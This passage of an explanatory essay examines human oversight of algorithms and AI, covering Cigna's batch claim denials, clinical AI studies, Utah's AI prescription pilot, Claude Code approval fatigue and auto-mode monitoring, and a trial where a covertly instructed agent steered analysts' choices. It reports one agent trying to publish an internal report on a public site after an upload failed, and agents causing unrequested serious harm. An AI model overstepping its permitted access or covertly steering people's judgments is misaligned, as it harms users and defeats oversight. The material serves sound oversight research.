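Engines have the same problem when they play each other. As another contributor to the Lichess thread explains, recent improvements in Stockfish hardly show up in games from the normal starting position, because nearly all those games are drawn. Its developers therefore start test games from openings that give one side a large advantage, so that a win and a draw are about equally likely. The Top Chess Engine Championship, a contest between programs, also uses unbalanced openings and has each pair of engines play every opening twice, swapping sides. An engine that wins with the better side and draws with the worse one has shown that it is stronger, so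 this method can reveal clear differences between engines that look equal from the normal start.

The same method could test the human contribution. A champion using their usual engines and computers would play a novice with identical equipment, who would accept the engine's first choice after a fixed time. They would play each unbalanced opening from both sides. If the champion scored better, the difference would come from the champion's choices, including how to divide the computing time.

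A second round could test the sceptics' reply by giving the novice two, four and then eight times as much computing power. If the novice caught up at double the power, the champion's skill would be worth about one extra computer. If the novice was still behind at eight times the power, the champion would be adding something that extra computing power can't easily replace.

Somebody in the Lichess thread suggested a simpler experiment: joining ICCF, giving Stockfish three minutes for each move and seeing whether every game ends in a draw. This would cost very little but require many games. If the engine lost one game in 20 without a skilled operator, it would still have a 44% chance of finishing a 16-game final undefeated. The experimenter would need about 60 games for a 95% chance of seeing at least one loss.

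The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) has been trying to reduce the number of draws, which Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts at around 98% of games in many tournaments. He describes a trial of a new tie-break that began in November 2025 with 13 strong players. A win is worth five points and an even draw gives each side two. If one side has more material (pieces and pawns) at the end of a drawn game, that side gets three points and the other gets one. One reader objected that the side with less material is sometimes winning, so the points may partly reward the wrong thing.

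Another ICCF event uses unbalanced openings like those in the engine championship. A participant in the forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (Uski, 2025) was glad to be in a tournament where most games would have a winner. The tournament's results could show whether some players consistently get more out of their engines than others, but not whether the better players had better ideas or just better computers, unless everyone used the same equipment.

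Organisers can also break ties by how well players predict their opponents' moves. During part of the game, each player submits with every move a guess at the opponent's reply and an answer to that reply, and scores a point if the opponent plays the predicted reply. BdF's *Nachrichten vom Weltfernschachverband*, a news page of the German correspondence chess federation, lists an open tournament with this system, announced in October 2025. The system is a doubtful measure of human skill, because a player can predict an opponent well by running the same engine.

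One of Nickel's readers proposed banning computers instead. A ban would be almost impossible to enforce when people play from home. Since January 2026, ICCF has required every event that counts towards its ratings to allow computers.

### What makes chess unusual

Chess players can learn much more from their decisions than judges or ethics boards can. Every game has a clear result, while much other work has no answer that anyone can check. Players can also return to a position and see what would have happened if they had accepted the engine's move, which a bail judge can't do with a defendant. If human choices still improve the engine's play, an experiment could show it within months.

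The engine also has the same objective as the player, to find the best move, so α equals 1 in Aghion and Tirole's model. With the simple cost curve used earlier, a principal whose subordinate knows the right answer 99% of the time should then be informed only 1% of the time. A player who cares only about the result has little reason to check such an engine. Players may have other reasons, such as enjoying the analysis. Entries for the championship's preliminary stage rose from 180 in 2025 to 221 in 2026, although the finals had become almost impossible to win.

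A bad move in correspondence chess harms nobody outside the game. A player who loses a drawn position loses half a point, whether the mistake was the engine's or the player's. Unlike somebody deciding whether software may delete a company's records, the player therefore has no reason to refuse a suggestion that is probably right. The player should overrule the engine only when their own move is more likely to be better.

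## Doctors who sign off on machine judgments

When a doctor accepts a machine's bad judgment, the patient may get the wrong diagnosis, the wrong drug or an unexpected bill. In experiments, doctors have accepted wrong advice and also rejected correct advice. Some doctors at an American insurer reportedly signed a machine's decisions without looking at the cases.

### Cigna's bulk denials

American health insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary. In many states, a doctor employed by the insurer, called a *medical director*, must first review the claim. In 2023 ProPublica reported that medical directors at Cigna, one of the largest insurers, had used a system called PxDx to refuse over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

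Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system uses software to check claims against a list of tests and treatments with the illnesses that justify them, and picks out the claims that don't match. According to former employees, medical directors then rejected these claims in batches with an electronic signature, without seeing the patients' records. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022.

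Cigna used to pay many small bills without checking them, because having a nurse and a doctor examine a claim could cost a few hundred dollars. The PxDx review therefore had not decayed from a more careful one, but it made refusing these bills cheap. In 2014, for example, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It was paying every claim for that test without opening the patient's file, and officials estimated that the change would lead to 17,800 more refusals a year and save about $2.4 million. After the change, Cigna refused claims that didn't match the list, still without anyone reading them.

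In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal who approves a bad proposal suffers for it and so has some reason to check. When Cigna wrongly refused a claim, the patient bore the cost, and the company expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor himself, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

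Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It described PxDx as a way to pay for routine screenings faster, and pointed out that patients had already received the care. Many of the refusals may have been correct under the patients' plans, since a fixed list can identify unnecessary tests. But a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim can't notice when the list is wrong.

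Cigna's ordinary reviews were also quick. A later ProPublica article, reposted by the campaign group PNHP, describes internal dashboards from early 2022 that allowed four minutes for a *prior authorisation*, the insurer's advance approval of expensive care. Medical directors complained that they couldn't do a good job in that time. Even so, at four minutes each, the 300,000 PxDx claims would have taken 20,000 hours to review instead of 100.

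### What a signature has to mean

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors did decide, using the PxDx algorithm. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), holding that Cigna could not read the promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

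At that stage of a lawsuit, a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' account is true. The ruling therefore settles what would count as a doctor's decision under these plans, but not how Cigna's doctors worked. The judge also dismissed part of the case. None of the plaintiffs had identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, and three could not challenge PxDx because Cigna's evidence showed that it had refused their claims another way. Patients evidently find it hard to tell whether a machine was involved in refusing a claim.

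Cigna (2025) then denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The court had scheduled a trial for November 2027. Patients are bringing a similar case about PxDx in Connecticut, and another group is suing UnitedHealth over its nH Predict algorithm. The UnitedHealth suit has survived a major challenge, and the company has had to turn over internal information, as Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*.

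Some states have passed laws about who may refuse a health insurance claim. Since January 2025 California has banned refusals based solely on AI, as Macasero (2025) reports in *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance*. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws later that year. Seven more states followed in 2026, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), though several of those laws don't take effect until 2027 or 2028.

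Rules against relying "solely" on AI might not have stopped Cigna, because a doctor signed every refusal. Georgia's new law goes a little further and requires a licensed professional to review and approve each refusal, but an insurer could still argue that a batch signature is an approval. Arizona's wording is much harder to satisfy because, according to the American Medical Association, a medical director must review each refusal individually and use independent medical judgment. Texas forbids automated systems to make such a decision even "partly".

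A law that covers only AI could miss PxDx, because a list that matches tests to diagnoses might not count as AI. Georgia's law also applies to other software, and Arizona's bars a medical director from relying solely on a recommendation from any source. Some plans aren't covered, however the law is worded. The Illinois law, for instance, excludes plans in which an employer pays the claims itself. President Trump has issued an order against "excessive" state regulation of AI, as KFF Health News reports, so some of these laws may face a federal challenge.

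Regulators will still have to find out whether the doctors use their judgment. Washington now requires annual reports on refusals made with AI, and Maryland requires quarterly reports on refusals in general and lets its insurance commissioner investigate large increases. Regulators would probably notice a jump of 17,800 refusals for one test in such figures, but they would not see a steady number of careless signatures.

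### An AI that got worse

Hospital doctors usually have more evidence than Cigna's medical directors did, and better reasons to look at it. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether such doctors would notice when an AI began to fail.

The researchers recruited 48 participants in Germany, whom the paper calls physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal, with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers said this AI had been 96% accurate in earlier testing, but they had edited its advice so that it was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also showed a picture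 of the sound from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

Half of the participants saw the AI's advice before they answered. The other half answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. Psychologists call this *cognitive forcing*, and the researchers expected it to help people resist bad advice.

| | First block | Last block |
|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy | 90% | 0% |
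| Participants with AI, both groups | 81% | 58% |
| Participants who saw the advice first | – | 65% |
| Participants who answered first | – | 52% |

Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 had noticed.

In the last block the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants could be correct only by overruling it. They did so 58% of the time, more often than most reviewers described so far, but most participants still didn't report a malfunction. Even a high override rate doesn't show that reviewers understand what is happening.

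The clearest evidence of harm comes from the group that answered before seeing the AI's advice. Their first answers did not get significantly worse over the four blocks, but their final answers did, which means that they changed many correct answers to wrong ones after seeing the advice. They did worse in the last block than people who saw the advice first, but with 24 people in each group and ten recordings, this difference could be chance. The study gives no evidence that cognitive forcing helped, and it is too small to show that it hurts.

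Participants gave up correct answers because they lost confidence in themselves faster than they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the advertised 96% accuracy made them doubt their own hearing. Deferring was reasonable at first. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, believes the AI is right 96% of the time, and assumes that their errors are independent. The doctor should expect to disagree with the AI on about 22 recordings in 100, and to be right in only three of those. But in the last block, the same doctor would privately disagree with it on eight recordings out of ten. That much disagreement should have made the doctor doubt the 96% figure, even without knowing who was right about any single recording.

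Real malfunctions are likely to be less extreme than an AI that is always wrong, and may be harder to notice. But in practice doctors can examine the patient, and they usually have more time to learn how a tool behaves than 40 recordings allow. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to spot a failing system, because they can watch its results across many patients.

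Experience made no difference in the heart-sound study, but it helped doctors a good deal in an earlier study of mammograms (breast X-rays) by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes the mammogram study, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

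| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong suggestions misled even the most experienced radiologists, though much less than the others. The practical effect depends on how often the AI is wrong. If it were wrong on 1 mammogram in 20 instead of 12 in 40, the figures in the table imply that the most experienced group would rate about 80% of mammograms correctly.

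### Doctors who reject good advice

Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for human oversight. A doctor with an AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the doctor alone. Participants met the second standard only while the AI was reliable, and even then they did not do better than the AI alone. In the opening block, the AI was right 90% of the time, and participants who could overrule it were right 81% of the time.

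The same thing happened with qualified specialists in *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*. Aortic stenosis is a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Five cardiologists read 200 ultrasound scans, half of which showed severe stenosis according to an expert panel. Without help, they misdiagnosed severe stenosis 20.6% of the time. The AI gave all 100 severe cases a high probability of severe stenosis. It also flagged some moderate cases, but no patients with mild or no narrowing.

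With the AI's help, the cardiologists worked faster and agreed with each other more often. But their misdiagnosis rate fell only slightly, and the study's main measure of accuracy did not improve significantly. Most of their mistakes involved patients with severe stenosis but an unusually small pressure difference across the valve. The cardiologists misdiagnosed many of these patients even though the AI had flagged them.

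If the doctors had accepted every flag, they would have missed no severe case in this sample, but they would have called some moderate cases severe. Whether that would be better overall depends on what a flag leads to. A mistaken flag does little harm if it only leads to another scan, but much more if it leads straight to heart surgery. Severe cases were also far more common in the sample than they would be in an ordinary clinic, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the AI's flags in daily use.

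Mahdavi et al. (2026) studied an AI that interprets heart images and found that cardiologists rejected its diagnoses at high and uneven rates. They mainly explained their disagreements by saying that the AI couldn't consider a patient's history and other illnesses. As with bail judges, such knowledge helps only those who weigh it well. Cardiologists who had more confidence in AI tools also needed to be surer of their own diagnosis before they would reject the AI's. One doctor may therefore accept a recommendation that another would reject, whatever the patient's condition.

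### The Swedish mammography trial

Doctors with AI can also do better than doctors without it, and the strongest evidence comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A trial there randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard reading or one with AI. The AI rated each mammogram's risk, so that two radiologists read only the riskiest and one read the rest. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

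Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers diagnosed either at a screening or before the next one, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI, and produced no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that the AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

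Cancers diagnosed between screenings are probably the best sign of what a reading missed. They were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the extra cancers found with the AI's help might have grown too slowly to ever harm the woman. Finding those would raise the detection rate without helping anybody, so the trial doesn't yet show how many lives the AI could save. But it is good evidence that one radiologist with this AI can safely replace two in most cases.

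This result is consistent with Dratsch's experiment, because an AI that badly misleads radiologists in the few cases where it is wrong can still improve their results overall if it is right much more often. The way the Swedish clinics used the AI probably mattered too. In the aortic stenosis study, the cardiologists read every scan and the AI only added its assessment. The Swedish clinics also used the AI to allocate the second radiologist's time, which can help even if no radiologist changes their mind about an image.

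The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it could not measure the effect of letting radiologists overrule the AI. They may have rejected many false alarms that the AI would have acted on, or dismissed some cancers that it marked.

### Losing the skill to disagree

A doctor who works with a good AI for years may become worse at doing the task alone. That would hardly matter while the AI worked, but it would make the doctor worse at checking its work, since noticing a mistake usually takes some of the same skill as doing the task.

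*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres began using an AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, but still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

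| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Each of the 19 doctors had performed over 2,000 colonoscopies. A fall of six percentage points would rarely occur by chance in samples of this size. The fall is also large enough to matter, because a missed adenoma can become a cancer before the next examination.

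However, the study only compared two periods, and other things changed between them. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may find fewer growths whether or not they have used an AI. The examinations with AI, in the last row of the table, also found somewhat fewer adenomas than the earlier ones without it. If the AI helps and only unaided skill declined, they should have found at least as many. The difference could be chance, but it could also mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

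Even if the AI caused the fall, three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may have looked less carefully because they had got used to a machine pointing things out. Careless habits might disappear within a week of switching the machine off, while a lost skill would take much longer to rebuild. To find out which happened, researchers could randomly give the AI to some doctors and not others, then remove it and follow both groups for several months.

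Although cognitive forcing did not improve accuracy in the heart-sound study, Schlicker and colleagues suggest that doctors who must give their own answer first might keep their skills for longer, but diagnose more slowly. Doctors who train with an AI from the start may be at the greatest risk because they have no earlier skill to fall back on, and we can't learn much about them from a study of experienced doctors.

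### Utah's plan to stop checking every prescription

Utah has planned from the outset to stop having reviewers look at every decision, whereas in the cases so far they were supposed to do so indefinitely. Under an agreement with the state, Doctronic is testing an AI that renews prescriptions for $4 each. State and federal laws don't normally let software do this, but Utah officials waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

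Accounts of the terms differ. Healthesystems describes a trial of 12 months in three phases:

- A doctor checks the renewals for the first 250 patients before they go to a pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards.
- The AI then continues until the trial ends.

The law firm Dinsmore writes instead, in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, that doctors must check the first 250 renewals of each class of drug and will later review a random sample of about 10%. On both accounts, doctors can stop a bad renewal at first, but later they can only discover it after it has been issued.

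In May 2026, while the trial was still in its first phase, the state published results for the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals, and the doctors would disagree with about 65.

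These doctors did not approve everything, but that doesn't show who was right when they disagreed with the AI. If the doctors were right, an AI acting alone would wrongly send out 65 prescriptions for every 1,000 requests. If they were too cautious, their review delayed patients who needed their medicine. The sample was small, and the doctors worked for Doctronic, which has a stake in the AI's success. Utah's AI office has started an independent review.

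A first batch of 250 is enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. Suppose the AI makes a dangerous error in one renewal out of 500. The first 250 then have a 61% chance of containing no such error, so even doctors who catch every error they see could miss the problem. The next 1,000 would probably include at least one, but the doctors would review it after the prescription had gone to the pharmacy. Later, when doctors review only a 10% sample, they would see about two of the roughly 20 dangerous errors in 10,000 renewals. That could show them that the system has a problem, but it wouldn't help most of the patients affected.

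Whether this is acceptable depends partly on how carefully doctors renew prescriptions now. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the AI should need access to the health records kept by a patient's regular doctor. It compared the benefits of such access with the information American clinicians routinely have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair, because a busy doctor who renews a prescription from a short request may not check much either. But a fault in the software could affect everyone who uses it, not only the patients of one careless doctor.

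Utah's medical board wrote to the state, concerned that the AI would authorise renewals without proper medical oversight. In reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) emphasised that a doctor approved every renewal in the first phase. This was true but didn't address the later phases, when the AI is supposed to act first. By July the board wanted the trial halted, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*.

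The state has expanded the experiment instead. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the experiment included pilots by three other companies (Legion, Nolla and August AI), and two large health systems (Intermountain and University of Utah Health) had signed on.

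## Programmers and analysts reviewing the work of AI agents

Doctronic's doctors check one prescription at a time, but a programmer who works with a *coding agent* may have to approve hundreds of small actions in a day. A coding agent is an AI program that works on a user's computer, reading files, writing code, running it and fixing what fails. Some of these actions are hard to undo, such as deleting a database.

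### Permission prompts

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that, by default, the agent used to ask for approval before every file change and every *shell command*, a text instruction to the computer. When it asks, the agent stops and shows a *permission prompt* with the proposed command, which might list the files in a folder or delete them all. The user has formal authority over each step and can approve or refuse it.

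An agent on a long task often stops to ask for permission, and users get used to clicking "approve". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for whole tasks.

The difference likely has several causes. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent will do, and users know what they want better than the agent does. A command is mostly about how to do it, which the agent often knows better. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent hasn't started yet. Many rejections may be requests for changes, like the ethics boards' edits to consent forms. Users who ask for plans may also be more careful than other users.

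Approving an agent's plan can't replace checking its commands, because the agent may do something that isn't in the plan. In one case at Anthropic, an agent couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Software blocked the attempt.

Users of Claude Code can switch off their own review of the agent's commands. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had set rules that let the agent run practically any command without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off.

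These users may still have been supervising the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. The approval rate doesn't count interruptions, which are a kind of refusal.

### The test with planted commands

Most commands that an AI agent asks to run are harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. To measure how often users catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

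The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic also gave the same commands to *auto mode*, software that checks each of the agent's actions before it runs, and this blocked 89%. The published totals imply the following split:

| | Software blocked the command | Software allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the testers had reviewed everything the software allowed, the two together would have stopped 943 commands instead of the 937 the software stopped alone, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the software blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands it missed were evidently harder for people to catch too.

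Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. The drop may be due to fatigue, or the testers who got past 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start.

The artificial setting could have skewed the result in either direction. The testers had no code of their own to lose in the test environment, and a programmer at work might look harder. They also knew that somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The sample is large enough to rule out a high catch rate among these testers, but a team protecting its own customer records could do considerably better.

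A catch rate is also hard to interpret without a false alarm rate, since software that blocked everything would catch 100%. Anthropic's article gives no false alarm rate for the experiment. It does say that the software blocks something in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode. That is rare enough to let most work continue, but it doesn't show how many blocks were justified.

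### Anthropic changes the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. When the software blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each step. The user is then reviewing an agent that is already having trouble. They will have seen few prompts and may be fresher, but even the freshest testers missed five out of six dangerous commands.

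Anthropic has a commercial interest in this change. Fewer interruptions let its agents run for hours, which makes its models more useful and probably increases customer use. In the article reporting the safety results, Anthropic also advertises that business customers in auto mode submit about 25% more proposed code changes. The company chose the test, which compared its software with typical users rather than with people who had the time and training to review commands well.

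The programmer Simon Willison asked two members of the Claude Code team how they run the agent safely, and they replied that "almost every single person" at Anthropic used auto mode.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded how much harm the agent had done and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that nobody had explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This difference agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users had chosen their own mode and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode.

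Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the software against artificial attacks. The software's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so the miss rate in ordinary use could be quite different. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to *production infrastructure*, the systems that customers depend on.

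### When checking stops paying

A programmer who stops reading commands isn't necessarily lazy. Suppose a share p of commands are bad, a check catches a bad one with probability c, a bad command that gets through does harm H, and each check costs k. On average, checking pays only if

p × c × H > k

For example, say a bad command does 100 units of harm, a reviewer catches half of the bad commands, and the effort of each check is equivalent to 1 unit of harm. If 10% of commands are bad, each check prevents 5 units of harm on average and is clearly worthwhile. At 2%, the harm prevented equals the effort. Below 2%, checking takes more effort than it is worth, although some bad commands still get through.

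The catch rate matters as much as the error rate. At the testers' average catch rate of 13.6%, the break-even point in this example rises from 2% to about 7%. At the 5% they managed after 50 prompts, it rises to 20%. A tired reviewer gets less from each check and so has another reason to skip it. Better tools could reverse this, e.g. by explaining in plain words what a command will delete.

An automated check also makes the human one less valuable. Suppose 5% of commands are bad. With the original figures, a human check prevents 2.5 units of harm and takes effort equivalent to 1 unit. If software first removes 89% of the bad commands, only about 0.6% of the rest are bad, and the same human check prevents about 0.3 units. Total harm is lower than before, but the reviewer now has good reason to stop checking, because the effort outweighs the harm it prevents.

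Some commands can do enough harm to be worth checking even when errors are very rare. Suppose a check takes 30 seconds of a programmer's time, worth 50 cents, and an accidental deletion would cost $50,000. If the programmer catches half of these errors, checking saves money on average when more than one command in 50,000 would cause such a deletion. So it can make sense to read every command that deletes data and none that only list files. A system that requests approval for both in the same way makes it harder for programmers to save their attention for the deletions.

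*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends something similar. It says people cannot approve every action as agents carry out longer and more complex tasks, and proposes that people make decisions at defined points, depending on how risky and reversible an action is. It would also relax the approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. The inequality gives a reason to be cautious about relaxing them. An agent that makes half as many mistakes deserves less checking only if its mistakes don't become more harmful, and people tend to give a trusted agent more important work.

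The reviewer may also bear only part of the harm. If a bad command does 100 units of harm to the company but only 10 to the programmer, checking is worthwhile for the company above an error rate of 2% and for the programmer only above 20%. At error rates between 2% and 20%, the company wants checks that the programmer has no selfish reason to make.

### Paying reviewers to stay alert

A company could try to close this gap by paying reviewers for correct results. Wharton business school professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that this becomes more expensive as the AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, explains that a company may rationally rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures. It may even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Dell'Acqua's recruiters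 similarly judged applications better with the worse AI.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version. In its model, the AI is wrong with probability p, and the more effort e a reviewer makes, the more likely they are to correct the error. The company sees whether the final answer is right but not how hard the reviewer looked.

Suppose the AI's answer is wrong with probability p, and a reviewer who puts in effort e corrects a wrong answer with probability e. The reviewer earns R for each answer that is correct after review, and finds the effort as unpleasant as losing e²/2 in pay. A reviewer who makes no effort still earns R whenever the AI is right. Effort earns an extra R only when the AI is wrong and the reviewer notices, so its expected net value is Rpe − e²/2, which is greatest when e = Rp. To get the reviewer to catch half of the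 errors, the company must set R at 0.5/p.

| AI's error rate | Pay needed per correct answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5 |
| 1% | 50 |
| 0.1% | 500 |

The effort costs the reviewer only 0.125 per task in each row. Nearly all the money rewards the reviewer for answers the AI got right without help. Yin and colleagues show that more complicated pay rules have the same problem if they depend only on the accuracy of the finished work. The required pay may grow more slowly, but it still grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

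The model doesn't allow fines. In the example, a fine of 500 for each missed error would produce the same effort when the AI is wrong once in 1,000 tasks, and the reviewer would lose only 0.25 per task on average. But if the company paid just enough to cover the reviewer's effort and average fines, a single fine would wipe out the pay for more than a thousand tasks, and few people would accept those terms.

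Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying a bonus to reviewers who correct them. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error and the bonus is 10, the reviewer in the example again chooses an effort of 0.5. The bonuses cost the company an average of 0.25 per task, however reliable the AI is. The scheme works only if reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones.

Paying reviewers bonuses for finding planted errors gives them a reason to look, but it doesn't make the search worthwhile for the company. If 0.1% of tasks contain a real error and reviewers catch half of them, bonuses of 0.25 per task are justified only when a missed error would cause harm of more than 500, measured in the same units.

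*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that planted errors can also reveal whether reviewers are becoming careless. If reviewers disagree with an agent less often over time and miss more planted errors, they have probably stopped looking closely.

Bonuses can also backfire. In an experiment in *When Thinking Pays Off*, static incentives led people to pursue the reward at the expense of good decisions, while dynamic incentives made them rely less on bad AI advice and improved the joint human-AI results.

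Another approach, suggested by Bastani and Cachon's result, is to use an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. If an agent makes 90% of its mistakes in a tenth of its tasks, a reviewer who knows which tasks those are can ignore the rest. If the same number of mistakes were scattered at random, the reviewer wouldn't know which tasks to ignore.

### Judgment calls with no right answer

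Planting an error requires knowing the right answer, and much expert work has no single right answer. When analysts estimate whether a policy works, they must decide what to measure and whom to compare, and competent people can disagree about both. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts still make these decisions when an agent does the work.

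*Who's Aligned to Whom*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reported a randomised trial of this assumption in October 2026. The researchers asked 50 people who professionally estimate causes and effects to analyse data with Claude Code, which ran an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In a task that took about an hour, each analyst had to recommend whether a fictional farming cooperative should extend its advisory service to all farms or end it.

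Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the researchers' diagram of the five decisions:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Adjust for differences between farms | Compare changes over time |
| Farms the result should cover | All members | Farms enrolled in the service |
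| Weight of each farm | By production | Equal |
| Recommendation | End the service | Extend it |

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions made it argue honestly for that option, without falsifying data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about any of this.

On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If they had ignored the agent, they would have agreed with it about half the time, because a coin flip determined the agent's option. We would expect 86% if the agent settled 72% of the decisions and the analysts settled the other 28% themselves, agreeing with the agent on half of those.

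This gives us a way to study review without an answer key. Nobody can say whether yield per hectare was the right measure, so we can't calculate how often the analysts catch errors. But if a coin flip changes the result, we know the result didn't come from the analyst's own judgment.

When analysts took a position before hearing the agent disagree, they switched in 60% of cases, and were 53 percentage points more likely to switch than when the agent agreed with them. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, adds that the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of decisions. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

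### From small choices to the recommendation

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it argued for one option, analysts were about 17 percentage points more likely to recommend that option, but this difference could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.069).

The agent may still have steered the recommendation through the earlier choices. Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations knowing only which options the agent had favoured. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. They hadn't planned this analysis and had only 50 analysts, so the 82% is less certain than the 86%.

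The cooperative's board wanted productivity to rise by about 3% to 4%. Suppose the service raises yields per hectare by 5% but also raises costs by 3%. The service meets the board's target if productivity is measured as yield per hectare, but not if it is measured as yield per unit of cost, which rises by only about 2%. An analyst who lets the agent choose the measure therefore lets it choose the recommendation, even if nobody discusses the recommendation with the agent.

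### Whose recommendation it was

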